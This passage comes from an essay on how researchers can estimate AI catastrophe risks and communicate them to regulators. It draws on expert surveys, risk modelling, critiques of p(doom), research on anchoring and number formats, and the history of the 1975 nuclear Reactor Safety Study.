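| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
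| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

The highest of these figures is about 70 times the 0.3% that FRI's experts gave for 2030, and most of that gap may come from the definitions. FRI asked about hundreds of millions of deaths, whereas in the Delphi study a large enough financial loss counted as catastrophic even if nobody died. The Delphi thresholds are also unequal, because a million deaths, valued at $10 trillion, is a hundred times the financial threshold. An analyst who multiplied 21.5% by the cost of a million deaths could greatly overstate the expected loss.

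The two projects also summarise their panels differently. FRI reports the median, while the Delphi study reports means, which a minority of very high answers can pull upwards. The Delphi study gives an interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities, but this describes how precisely the survey measured the panel's average opinion, not how uncertain the risk is. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies.

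The panel probably overrepresents people who are concerned about AI, because some members nominated themselves and 20% of the 826 people the team invited directly or through colleagues took part. The categories also overlap, so the percentages shouldn't be added together. For example, an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon could count under both of the first two rows.

An agency could cite the drop from 21.5% to 12% as a sign that specialists think the risk can be reduced, but couldn't use it in an impact analysis as the risk reduction from a particular rule. The study never specified the mitigations, so each participant may have imagined a different set of policies. It also included no question about what any of those policies would cost.

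### Building an estimate from its parts

A model of a specific scenario can connect a rule to its effect more directly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure from the research organisation SaferAI, which has so far tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

The modellers first choose a type of attacker, target and method of attack. They break the scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack. They estimate these for attackers who use little or no AI, and then use test results for AI models. Experts consider a series of increasingly difficult test problems and judge, for each one, how likely a step would be to succeed if attackers had a model that could solve that problem but none harder.

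Each expert gives a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values, discusses these estimates with the others, and may revise them. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and combines them to produce a distribution of total losses.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 criminal groups each attempt five attacks a year. Each attack has three steps, with chances of success of 50%, 40% and 10%, so 2% of attempts succeed. That makes ten successful attacks a year, which cost $30 million at $3 million each. If an AI model raises the third step's chance of success to 30%, the yearly loss triples to $90 million. A safeguard that lowered that chance to 20% would save $30 million a year, which an agency could compare directly with the safeguard's cost.

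Anyone who doubts the total can say which step is wrong. The SaferAI team tested whether reviewers would notice bad inputs by falsifying three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was only one expert, in a field with plenty of data. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they have few real outcomes to check the models against.

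They also expect the method to underestimate risk where rare, enormous losses dominate, as in a catastrophe. The method leaves out some connections between the parts, for example that more criminals may attempt an attack once it becomes easier. One scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work, and the scenarios modelled so far don't add up to a total risk. The team believes the approach would also work for loss of control, but the comparison with a world without AI would not, because without AI there is nothing to lose control of.

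A model of this kind also covers only harms that somebody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose writing disaster scenarios systematically and having insurance underwriters price them. Their precedent is the US government's terrorism insurance programme, which asked insurers to estimate their losses from a kind of attack that has never happened, in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta.

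In one of the paper's AI examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in twenty New York subway cars. Underwriters would estimate how many times a year to expect such an event, λ, and the average loss if it occurs, ξ, which gives an expected yearly loss of λ × ξ. An analyst who looks mainly at past events has only a probability π of considering this imagined one, and therefore underestimates the loss by (1 − π) × λ × ξ on average. For a disaster that would happen once in 200 years and cost $40 billion, the expected loss is $200 million a year. If π is 25%, the analyst would miss an average of $150 million of that.

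The scenarios are priced by underwriters who did not write them. With no attachment to a frightening story, they can decide that it is extremely unlikely, so the procedure might lower some estimates. Carpenter and colleagues concede that it could also backfire if the underwriters are as alarmed as the writers. Their basic model assumes that the underwriters' errors in judging losses average out to zero, but a shared bias would not. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers were mainly asked how large the losses would be, so it is a weaker precedent for estimating how often they would occur. Underwriters have far less evidence for judging how often someone will use AI to attack a subway.

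### The case against extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to using probabilities of AI extinction in public policy. They argue that a state that limits people's freedom must give reasons that go beyond a contested belief, whereas a bettor need not explain the odds they offer on a horse race. If a government stops companies from releasing open AI models because of a forecast, those affected are entitled to know what supports that forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three possible grounds for such a forecast.

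The first is past experience. A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, known as a reference class. Forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They grant that no event has one correct reference class and that the difference between car accidents and AI extinction is a matter of degree.

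Theory can sometimes make up for missing experience. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them to estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. The danger from AI depends on inventions and on how governments and companies behave, and no comparable theory of either exists.

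Without experience or theory, a forecaster can only offer a personal judgment. Participants in the 2022 tournament explained their forecasts at length, but Narayanan and Kapoor found that the explanations were mostly speculation anyone might offer. Harford (2026) similarly suggests in the column *The problem with P(doom)* that people who can't keep track of all the considerations make up a number.

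Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and those who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They write that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment in parts of the AI safety community. They add that common scoring rules heavily penalize forecasters for giving almost no chance to something that then happens, which encourages high estimates.

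Their objection is narrower than their title suggests. They accept forecasts of extinction as an academic activity and think such forecasts may help companies make private decisions. They support forecasting AI milestones, such as performance on a test or effects on the economy, because these forecasts can be checked often enough to show who forecasts well. They want forecasters to publish a clear account of their process and evidence with every forecast, and they say policymakers should ignore bare averages from surveys of researchers.

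### How many forecasts would expose an exaggerator

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that track records can't show who exaggerates rare dangers. If track records could show this, an official could rely on them without understanding a forecaster's reasons.

Suppose forecaster F always gives the true probability of an event, and forecaster G does the same except that G never goes below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Both forecasters are graded by the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Narayanan and Kapoor say each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before there was a 95% chance that F had the better score.

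The answer depends on an assumption that is easy to miss, which is that F and G forecast different sets of events. Let ε be G's floor of 1%. F and G give different answers only when the true probability is below ε, which is the case for one question in a hundred. On those questions F leads by ε/4 on average, so over all questions the average lead is ε²/4, or 0.000025. If *V* is the variance of the difference between their scores on one forecast each, the number of forecasts each must make is approximately:

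*N* = 2.71 × *V* / (average lead)²

The 2.71 is the square of 1.645, the number of standard errors that corresponds to 95%. When F and G answer different questions, luck affects each score separately. The variance of one score is 1/4, so *V* is 1/2 and *N* is about 2 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor's lower figure is 1/ε⁴, a rough order of magnitude.

When both answer the same questions, their scores are identical on 99 out of 100, so most of the luck cancels out and *V* falls to about ε²/4. If every question also concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, their scores differ on every one, and both the lead and the variance rise to about ε/4.

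| Questions | Average lead | *V* | Forecasts needed from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different for F and G | 0.000025 | 0.5 | about 2 billion |
| The same for both | 0.000025 | 0.000025 | about 110,000 |
| The same, and all about rare events | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | about 1,100 |

The formula treats the total lead as normally distributed, but the distribution is lopsided because only a handful of the rare events would happen. Allowing for this raises the last two results to about 140,000 and 1,400. The essay also gives a figure of a trillion for the Brier score, which is based on squared errors, but that figure falls to about 80,000 once F and G answer the same questions.

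Gross exaggeration would show up even sooner. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, that is evidence that the forecaster overestimates, because accurate forecasts would produce that result only about 5% of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong to say that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare risks. A large tournament about rare events could detect it, and AI forecasters make such a tournament more practical because they can answer many questions.

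This correction doesn't affect their other argument about track records. Even if a forecaster proves excellent at estimating the odds of rare bank failures, dam collapses and disease outbreaks, an official would still have to assume that the skill extends to human extinction from AI. The 2022 tournament found no link between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk. The obstacle is the lack of similar events, and collecting more forecasts doesn't remove it.

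### Replies to the objection

A commenter on the essay replies that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the danger. They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the commenter asks why governments should not also want policies that work if the risk is high.

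Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, so they don't discuss possible underestimates. That rule is reasonable for a court reviewing a ban, but it is a weaker guide for an agency choosing among policies, because people whom a catastrophe would harm also have a claim on the government. Evidence since 2024 has made underestimates harder to set aside. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would advance, and FRI's experts think rapid progress makes a catastrophe several times more likely. These errors about progress don't prove that forecasts of catastrophe are too low, but they weaken the presumption that those forecasts are too high.

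The claim that scoring rules inflate estimates is also doubtful. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance could equally well be 0.1% or 10%. Under the logarithmic score, the forecaster's best answer is 5.05%, the average of the two. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that the rule rewards the average, but suggest that the median may be closer to what people mean by a true belief. A cost-benefit analysis should use the average, because that is the probability the forecaster's beliefs imply. The estimate should still show both possibilities, because 5.05% alone suggests far more certainty than the forecaster has.

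Another reply is that officials who are given no number still rely on an implicit one. Masur and Posner made this point about ordinary regulations, and it applies equally when a government decides to leave AI alone. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that an official does not need a probability to choose a policy that is sensible across a wide range of estimates. That is a good answer for a cheap measure, such as protecting whistleblowers, but not for an expensive one, such as a long pause in training large models, which may be worthwhile if the risk is 10% and wasteful if it is 0.01%. The official then has to decide which estimates to take seriously, and a researcher who stays silent leaves that decision to someone who may know less.

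A second comment under the essay supports the critics with the question of what an estimate of AI catastrophe assumes about efforts to prevent one. Astronomers can calculate the danger from asteroids by assuming that nobody tries to deflect them. AI has no clear equivalent, because companies would try to make their systems controllable anyway, since customers want products that do as they are told. This is a serious problem for a p(doom) with no stated conditions. It matters less for the baseline probability in an impact analysis, which assumes only that the agency does not adopt the rule and includes whatever companies would do anyway.

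### Which estimates survive

The objections apply most strongly to a single figure for extinction decades from now, and much less to estimates of nearer and smaller events. A researcher deciding whether to give a regulator a number can ask whether anyone will be able to check it, or at least some of the steps behind it, before the rule comes up for revision. They should also ask whether well-informed people who disagree about AI in general reach similar estimates. If they don't, the researcher should find out whether the regulator would make the same choice under the lowest estimate as under the highest.

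| Estimate | Main support | What a researcher can defend |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches a precisely defined capability within two or three years | Scored forecasts, most of which have been too slow | A probability |
| AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the early 2030s | Smaller incidents, and near agreement between experts and superforecasters | A probability with a range |
| One kind of cyberattack causes greater yearly losses because of AI | Records of attacks, test results and a model of the steps | A range in dollars, with the steps shown |
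| AI causes more than a million deaths by 2030 | Panel estimates for other thresholds, and models of parts of the process | A wide range, with reasons |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Personal judgment | A personal view, kept out of the calculation |

Turner's estimate of "roughly one in three" for an AI takeover belongs in the last row unless he can break it into steps that others can examine. He can still tell legislators that he believes it. But an agency that used it in an impact analysis would have little to say if a company asked why the figure was not 3%.

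Published surveys allow a rough check on estimates of the chance of a million deaths by 2030. FRI's experts gave a 0.3% chance to a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. A disaster that kills at least a million people must be at least as likely, so anyone who accepts their figure should go no lower. The highest Delphi figure for a single risk, 21.5%, includes purely financial disasters, so the chance of a million deaths from that risk should be smaller. A researcher whose range lies between these figures is within published expert opinion. One who goes outside them could still be right but should expect to explain why.

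## Allow for the effect of the number on officials' judgment

An estimate that stands up to criticism can still mislead the official who hears it. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people react to numbers, mostly with students and online volunteers, but also with judges, military officers and civil servants. Little of this work concerns catastrophes, so a researcher has to judge how far each finding applies.

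### Anchoring in the laboratory and in court

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstration of anchoring in 1974. An experimenter spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant, then asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. Participants then gave their own estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people whose wheel stopped at 10, and 45% among those whose wheel stopped at 65.

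Other researchers have reproduced the effect many times. For the Many Labs project, Klein and colleagues (2014) put four anchoring questions to more than 6,000 people, and all four produced larger shifts than in the original study. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a statistical review of 2,601 effects, finds that people shown a high anchor answer 0.825 standard deviations higher, on average, than people shown a low one. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 80% of the high-anchor group answer above the low-anchor group's average. The gap remains large after correcting for journals' preference for positive results.

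The same review finds weaker effects, or none, when the number is random, when people just happen to see it, or when it measures something other than what they are judging. Rewards for accuracy and training against the bias also reduce the effect. Little of this applies to a catastrophe estimate, because it comes from an expert and is in the same units as the judgment the official has to make.

The estimate also differs from the wheel because it contains information, so an official who knows little about AI may be sensible to move towards an expert's figure. The official makes a mistake if they move further than the evidence justifies, or let an estimate of one event influence their judgment of another. For example, an official who has heard "one in three" for an AI takeover might raise their guess about human extinction, a narrower event.

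Professional experience doesn't reliably prevent anchoring. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combined 29 studies in which 8,549 participants set damages or prison terms after seeing a figure. In the studies that included a control group, the anchor shifted decisions by an average of 0.58 standard deviations. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because the team found signs that weak results had gone unpublished.

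In German studies that Bystranowski and colleagues review, participants, including practising judges, gave longer sentences after hearing a higher figure from a prosecutor, a journalist or even a computer science student. Participants followed the prosecutor's demand even when they knew it was random. This seems to conflict with the finding that random numbers have weak effects. The difference may be that a sentencing demand looks like a legal argument whatever its source. A probability from a well-known AI researcher would seem similarly authoritative.

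An extreme number may also backfire. Some studies found that an absurdly large claim for damages made the plaintiff less credible and reduced the award, but others found that awards kept rising with the claim.

### Why a policy debate may be different

Anchoring effects found in the laboratory may not carry over to a contested policy debate. In a typical experiment, people see one number and give a numerical answer to an unfamiliar question within minutes. An official following AI news could have seen half a dozen numbers by September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists estimates of over 10% from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, 10% to 20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and as much as 20% from Elon Musk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which is a different event.

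Rival numbers seem to weaken the effect of any single one. When 475 German law students read sentencing recommendations from both the prosecution and the defence, both influenced the sentences they chose, and the order made no difference. Bystranowski and colleagues also describe an earlier review of negotiation experiments, in which anchors had less effect on professionals and less effect when other figures were present, though neither difference was statistically significant. Several estimates that all lie between 10% and 25% might not help much, since they would pull officials' judgment in the same direction.

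The 2022 forecasting tournament offers some evidence about anchoring in a real dispute over AI risk. Strong anchoring should have drawn the two groups' estimates together, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few minds changed, even among the most active participants. Many of them had thought about the subject for years, though. A council member who first considers the question at a hearing has less prior knowledge to weigh against the first figure they hear.

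It is also unclear whether an anchor changes people's beliefs, by making them recall facts that fit the number, or only changes how they translate those beliefs into numbers. Bystranowski and colleagues think the evidence doesn't favour either theory. In one experiment they cite, a larger claim led people to award more damages but not to think the injury was worse. If officials react the same way, a high estimate could raise the probability they write down without changing their view of a bill.

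Anchoring therefore matters most for officials who must produce a figure, such as an agency analyst who needs a baseline probability. It is a reason to give them a range rather than a single number, ideally with estimates from people who disagree. The case for a range is an inference from the experiments with rival figures, since a range also shows the reader more than one number. In a private briefing, the researcher can ask the analyst to write down an estimate before hearing anyone else's. A legislator choosing between yes and no is less exposed to anchoring, so it is a weaker reason to withhold a number from them.

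### What national security officials did with percentages

Intelligence agencies have long avoided percentages, partly because they fear that a number makes a subjective judgment look more scientific than it is. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) calls this the "illusions of rigor" argument and tests it on 407 national security officials at two US military colleges. Of these, 62% were American officers at around the rank of lieutenant colonel or colonel, 13% were foreign officers, and 25% were civilians from intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies. The paper also reports the same kinds of test on 3,017 paid online participants.

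In the first experiment, people read about a proposed military action. One scenario was a raid to free three American aid workers held in Syria. Half the readers learned that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected site and that, if so, special forces were "very likely" to bring them out alive. The others read that the chances were 65% and 80%. Everyone then rated their support for the raid, and their support for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales.

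Among the 199 officials who judged only the hostage raid, those given numbers supported the raid less than those given words (an average of 4.52 against 5.33) and supported waiting more (4.11 against 3.14). If numbers created an illusion of rigour, they should have had the opposite effect. The online participants also became more cautious when given numbers. Among the other 208 officials, who read three scenarios each, numbers lowered support by only 0.10 of a point, which could easily be chance. The experiment is good evidence against an illusion of rigour, but weaker evidence that percentages make officials careful.

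The wording may explain some of the caution. The verbal version called civilian casualties "unlikely", and the numerical version gave them a 35% chance. Friedman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people took "unlikely" to mean about 16%. Officials who read the percentages may have opposed the raid partly because it looked more dangerous to civilians.

Both versions also stressed that the analysts' judgments were subjective and based on incomplete information. A researcher who gives regulators a percentage should include the same warning, because the experiment didn't test numbers without it. The printed hostage scenario also didn't include any probability below 35%, so it can't show how officials treat a 1% chance of disaster.

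Even if numbers make officials cautious, it is unclear what a cautious official would do about AI. In the experiment, acting was the risky choice and waiting was the safe one. An official given a percentage might ask for another study if they see a new AI rule as the action, or delay a model's release if they see the release as the action. A researcher who wants the estimate to inform a decision about a rule should also state the risk of waiting.

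In the second experiment, the officials estimated probabilities themselves. They answered 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or seven verbal terms. After converting the answers to a common scale, Friedman and colleagues found that the officials' average error score was 14% worse with percentages. Officials using percentages gave more extreme answers than their knowledge justified. The least accurate officials accounted for most of the difference, which was not statistically significant among those who scored better than the median.

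If a researcher withholds a number, someone in the agency may have to invent one and may be too sure of it. Training seems to help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly improved national security officials' judgments, in a study of 1,894 of them. Researchers who estimate probabilities are prone to the same overconfidence, so they have reason to give a range and to make it wider than feels natural.

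### The same question in percentages and in odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect by accident. Beside its tournament it surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave their estimates of extinction by 2100 as percentages. In a follow-up it asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X" instead. It first showed them ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). These were the median answers:

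| Extinction by 2100 | Answer as a percentage | Answer as "1 in X", after examples |
|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| From AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate for all causes fell by a factor of 750,000 and the estimate for AI by a factor of 600,000, though the danger hadn't changed. The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so their effects can't be separated. People who answer in percentages may think mainly of whole numbers from 1 to 99, so even a dismissive answer is 1% or more. The lightning and president examples may also have lowered the answers.

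Differences of this size would outweigh every other factor in a cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a rule would cut the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. The rule is worth $20 billion if the baseline risk is 2%, but only about $33,000 if it is 1 in 30 million.

An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity under its announcement, thought the format probably mattered less to the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the employee cited no test of it, and the wording of a question can affect specialists' answers too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed AI researchers about future milestones using two question formats. One asked for the year by which an event would have, say, a 50% chance of having happened, and the other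 asked for the chance that it would happen within a given number of years. The two formats should produce consistent answers, but the researchers' answers differed between them on every prediction question, and the survey team had to average the results.

The experiment suggests that an official who receives "5%" may have no stable number of their own to compare it with. It doesn't show directly how officials will react, because its participants were producing estimates, not receiving them. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely might express that belief as 2% and find 5% a little high, or express it as one in several million and find 5% absurd. The researcher can't tell from either reaction whether the official disagrees with them about the evidence.

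A researcher should still give the number, because "very unlikely" would leave the same confusion in place, but should not send it as a bare percentage. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends giving a statistic in several formats, such as 5% and five out of every hundred. For an event that can happen only once, the second format needs adapting: "if we faced a hundred situations as uncertain as this one, I would expect the catastrophe in about five." Comparisons with familiar risks would also help, but the follow-up survey suggests that the choice of examples may change the answer, so a researcher should include some risks that are more likely than the catastrophe and some that are less likely.

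### How small and large probabilities sound

Percentages below 1% are awkward because they need decimals. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* suggests frequencies instead, but warns against comparing risks written as "1 in X". Readers sometimes take the larger number for the larger risk, and think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. A common denominator avoids this. The panel estimates of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 become 3 in 1,000 and 20 in 1,000, so an official can easily see that the second is nearly seven times the first.

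A small probability may also seem larger or smaller depending on how it is written. One commenter on the tournament thought that 0.1% feels low while one in a thousand feels high. That is only an intuition, but it suggests that a researcher could, deliberately or by accident, make the same estimate look alarming or negligible. Giving both forms makes this less likely.

Whether a larger number seems high depends on the estimates a person hears from those around them. In 2023 Lina Khan, who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission, put her p(doom) at about 15% and presented this as optimistic. She was a senior regulator, not an AI researcher trying to shock people. Her figure is slightly less than the chance of rolling a six with one die, and it seems optimistic only next to higher estimates.

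Axios describes the same gap between AI companies and everyone else. People inside a lab can use a p(doom) of 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside hear it as they would a one-in-ten chance of a plane crashing. Representative Ro Khanna heard it roughly as outsiders do. He cited a 10% chance of human extinction and immediately made five proposals, including a federal agency like those for nuclear power and aircraft, and criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models (Khanna, 2026).

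Officials were divided, as they were over Bill Gates's warning. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reports that more members of Congress called for new rules. However, The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) reports that Pentagon officials dismissed the talk of apocalypse as part of a recurring panic about data centres.

A researcher who says 10% because there is little evidence should give a range instead, since the official will probably take a single figure as a measured risk. A researcher who has worked through the steps and does mean one in ten can say so, but should also explain what a one-in-ten chance would mean for a risk the official already regulates. Neither researcher should withhold an estimate just because officials may interpret it differently.

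### Whether a range costs trust

Researchers sometimes fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether it reduces trust in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran five experiments on 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, some with a statement of uncertainty and some without. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of the loss came from verbal statements, such as a remark that the true figure might be higher or lower, rather than from numerical ranges.

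So a researcher who worries about trust does better to say "between 0.5% and 15%" than "4%, but this is very uncertain". But the experiments were done on the public, not officials, and concerned things that people can measure. A researcher who gives a thirtyfold range for an event that has never happened is admitting to much more ignorance. Some officials may conclude that the researcher knows nothing useful, so the researcher should explain what would have to be true for the risk to lie near each end. A single figure can also damage credibility, as EPA's complaint of "a false sense of precision" shows.

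### What happens to credibility afterwards

A forecaster who gives an event a low probability may look foolish if it happens. Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2019), in *When unlikely outcomes occur*, compared how people judged a forecaster after such an event, depending on how the forecaster had expressed the chance. The forecaster lost the least credibility after giving a number, whether a single figure or a range, and lost more after calling the event "unlikely", even though the word stood for a chance of about 20%.

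The researcher's reputation would be a minor concern in a catastrophe that kills millions, so the finding is more relevant to the smaller events that researchers also forecast, such as an AI incident that causes 50 deaths. If that incident happens in 2029, a researcher who gave it a 15% chance by 2031 can point to the figure, but one who called it unlikely will have to argue about what the word meant. This favours giving a number or a range over using words.

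A researcher who estimates a 10% chance of catastrophe over ten years should think it 90% likely that none will occur and that the warning will look like a false alarm. Suppose one researcher says 10%, another says 1%, and an official finds them equally credible. Ten years without a catastrophe should raise the official's confidence in the lower estimate only from 50% to about 52%, because both researchers thought a decade without one was the most likely result. Officials may not reason this way unless someone explains it in advance, ideally when the researcher gives the estimate.

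## Prepare for selective quotation and dismissal

Once an estimate is public, other people choose which parts of it to repeat. US officials learned this in the 1970s, after they published the first full calculation of the odds of a nuclear reactor disaster, and AI researchers learned it in September and October 2026. The officials wanted to reassure the public and the researchers wanted to warn it, but in both cases opponents dismissed the figures and supporters often quoted them carelessly.

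### A disaster with no calculated odds

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, at first described the danger of a reactor accident without calculating its probability. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for the AEC that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The AEC polled experts and put the chance at about one in a million per reactor per year, but conceded that nobody would ever know the exact figure. Bartel (2016) recounts in *WASH-1400*, a history of the period, that some experts refused to give a number because doing so would suggest that anyone could calculate one.

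The study became popular with opponents of nuclear power. Dixy Lee Ray, who later chaired the AEC, called it an "albatross around our necks" (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). Because reactors had grown larger, a 1965 update put the worst case at perhaps 45,000 deaths. The AEC looked for probabilities to present alongside that figure. One contractor could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation, which would allow two a year among 1,000 reactors. Another method gave odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's staff thought both estimates useless, and the agency withheld the update until a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue.

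Companies' figures were no more believable. General Electric estimated a chance of less than one in 400 trillion that a reactor would fail to shut down when it should. Experts in three countries put the chance between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities".

### How the Reactor Safety Study calculated the odds

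In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a study of both the consequences and the probabilities of accidents. He warned Hanauer to expect "a significant lack of precision" in the result. The study took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. Before it was finished, Congress had abolished the AEC and handed regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

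Rasmussen's team combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree begins with a failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. A fault tree starts from the failure of one of those systems and traces it back to the pump failures, valve failures and human errors that could cause it. Engineers had records of how often pumps and valves fail, so they could estimate how often a whole system would fail even if that system had never failed.

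Suppose, with invented figures, that a pipe in a reactor bursts once in 1,000 years of operation, and that either of two emergency pumps can cool the core. If each pump fails one time in 100, and the failures are unrelated, both fail one time in 10,000. The core then melts after a burst pipe once in 10 million years. But a crew might service both pumps wrongly, so that they fail together. If such errors add a one-in-1,000 chance of losing both pumps, a melt becomes eleven times as likely. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and an analyst who overlooks it can greatly underestimate the risk.

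The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) then matched the possible releases of radioactivity with weather records and census data, in 140,000 combinations, to estimate how many people would die. These are its main results. Early deaths are those within about a year of the accident.

| Event | Chance per reactor per year | Chance per year with 100 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Core melt | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 |
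| 10 or more early deaths | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30,000 |
| 100 or more early deaths | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more early deaths | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |

The first row surprised the experts, including Rasmussen. Many had assumed that the chance of a melt was one in a million, but the study's estimate was 50 times that. Small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that engineers had spent years guarding against. But the team expected a typical melt to kill nobody outside the plant.

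### The comparison with meteors

Most people learned of the study through its executive summary, which began as public relations. According to Wellock, AEC commissioner James Ramey, a passionate supporter of nuclear power, had a section added comparing reactors with everyday dangers. The published version said 100 reactors were as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteor striking a US population centre. It put a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in 5 billion, compared with one in 4,000 for a car crash. The NRC's press release repeated the one-in-5-billion figure and called the overall risk very low, but did not lead with the one-in-200 yearly chance of a meltdown.

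The comparison with meteors depended on counting only early deaths, a condition that the summary put in a footnote. Later in the summary, the team estimated that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year would cause fewer than ten early deaths but about 170 extra cancers a year, or roughly 5,000 if that rate lasted 30 years. Doctors might never detect the increase, because it would be only 1% in the exposed population of 10 million, and the charts did not show it.

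The comparison also put plane crashes, which statisticians could count, beside a reactor risk that had to be calculated because no US commercial reactor had ever melted down. Notes under the charts gave the uncertainty in the reactor probabilities as a factor of five either way, so the one in a million could have been one in 200,000. Ray had earlier compared a major accident to drawing four of a kind at poker twice, though poker odds, unlike the reactor estimates, can be calculated exactly.

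As people repeated the estimate, they dropped its remaining conditions. In January 1979, on the *Nuclear Reactors* episode of television's The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Jim Lehrer told viewers that the study had found a "serious nuclear accident" about as likely as a meteor hitting a city, once in a million years. That figure was for accidents that quickly kill at least 1,000 people. Viewers who counted a core melt as serious would have underestimated its chance by a factor of 5,000. Representative Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee overseeing nuclear policy, complained on the programme that people had also used the study to help pass a law limiting the industry's liability for accidents.

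A researcher who estimates an AI risk should expect most officials to read only the summary, and should write it personally. If the figure covers only deaths, or only the first year, the researcher should state that in the same sentence as the figure. Comparisons with familiar dangers, as in the lightning and dice examples, help explain the size of a risk, but the researcher should add that the AI figure is less certain than the one it is compared with.

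### What the review found and what people made of it

Udall's complaints led the NRC to appoint seven experts in 1977 under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded that they could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. They were certain that its error ranges were too narrow, but could not say by how much.

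The reviewers found errors in both directions. Rasmussen's team had given operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, which made the risk look larger. But poor treatment of common-cause failures and doubts about missing accident sequences suggested that the study had understated the risk. The reviewers were also unconvinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study claimed. They criticised its statistics and found its calculations too hard to follow for outsiders to check them properly. In some cases the team had ignored or evaded sound criticism of its draft.

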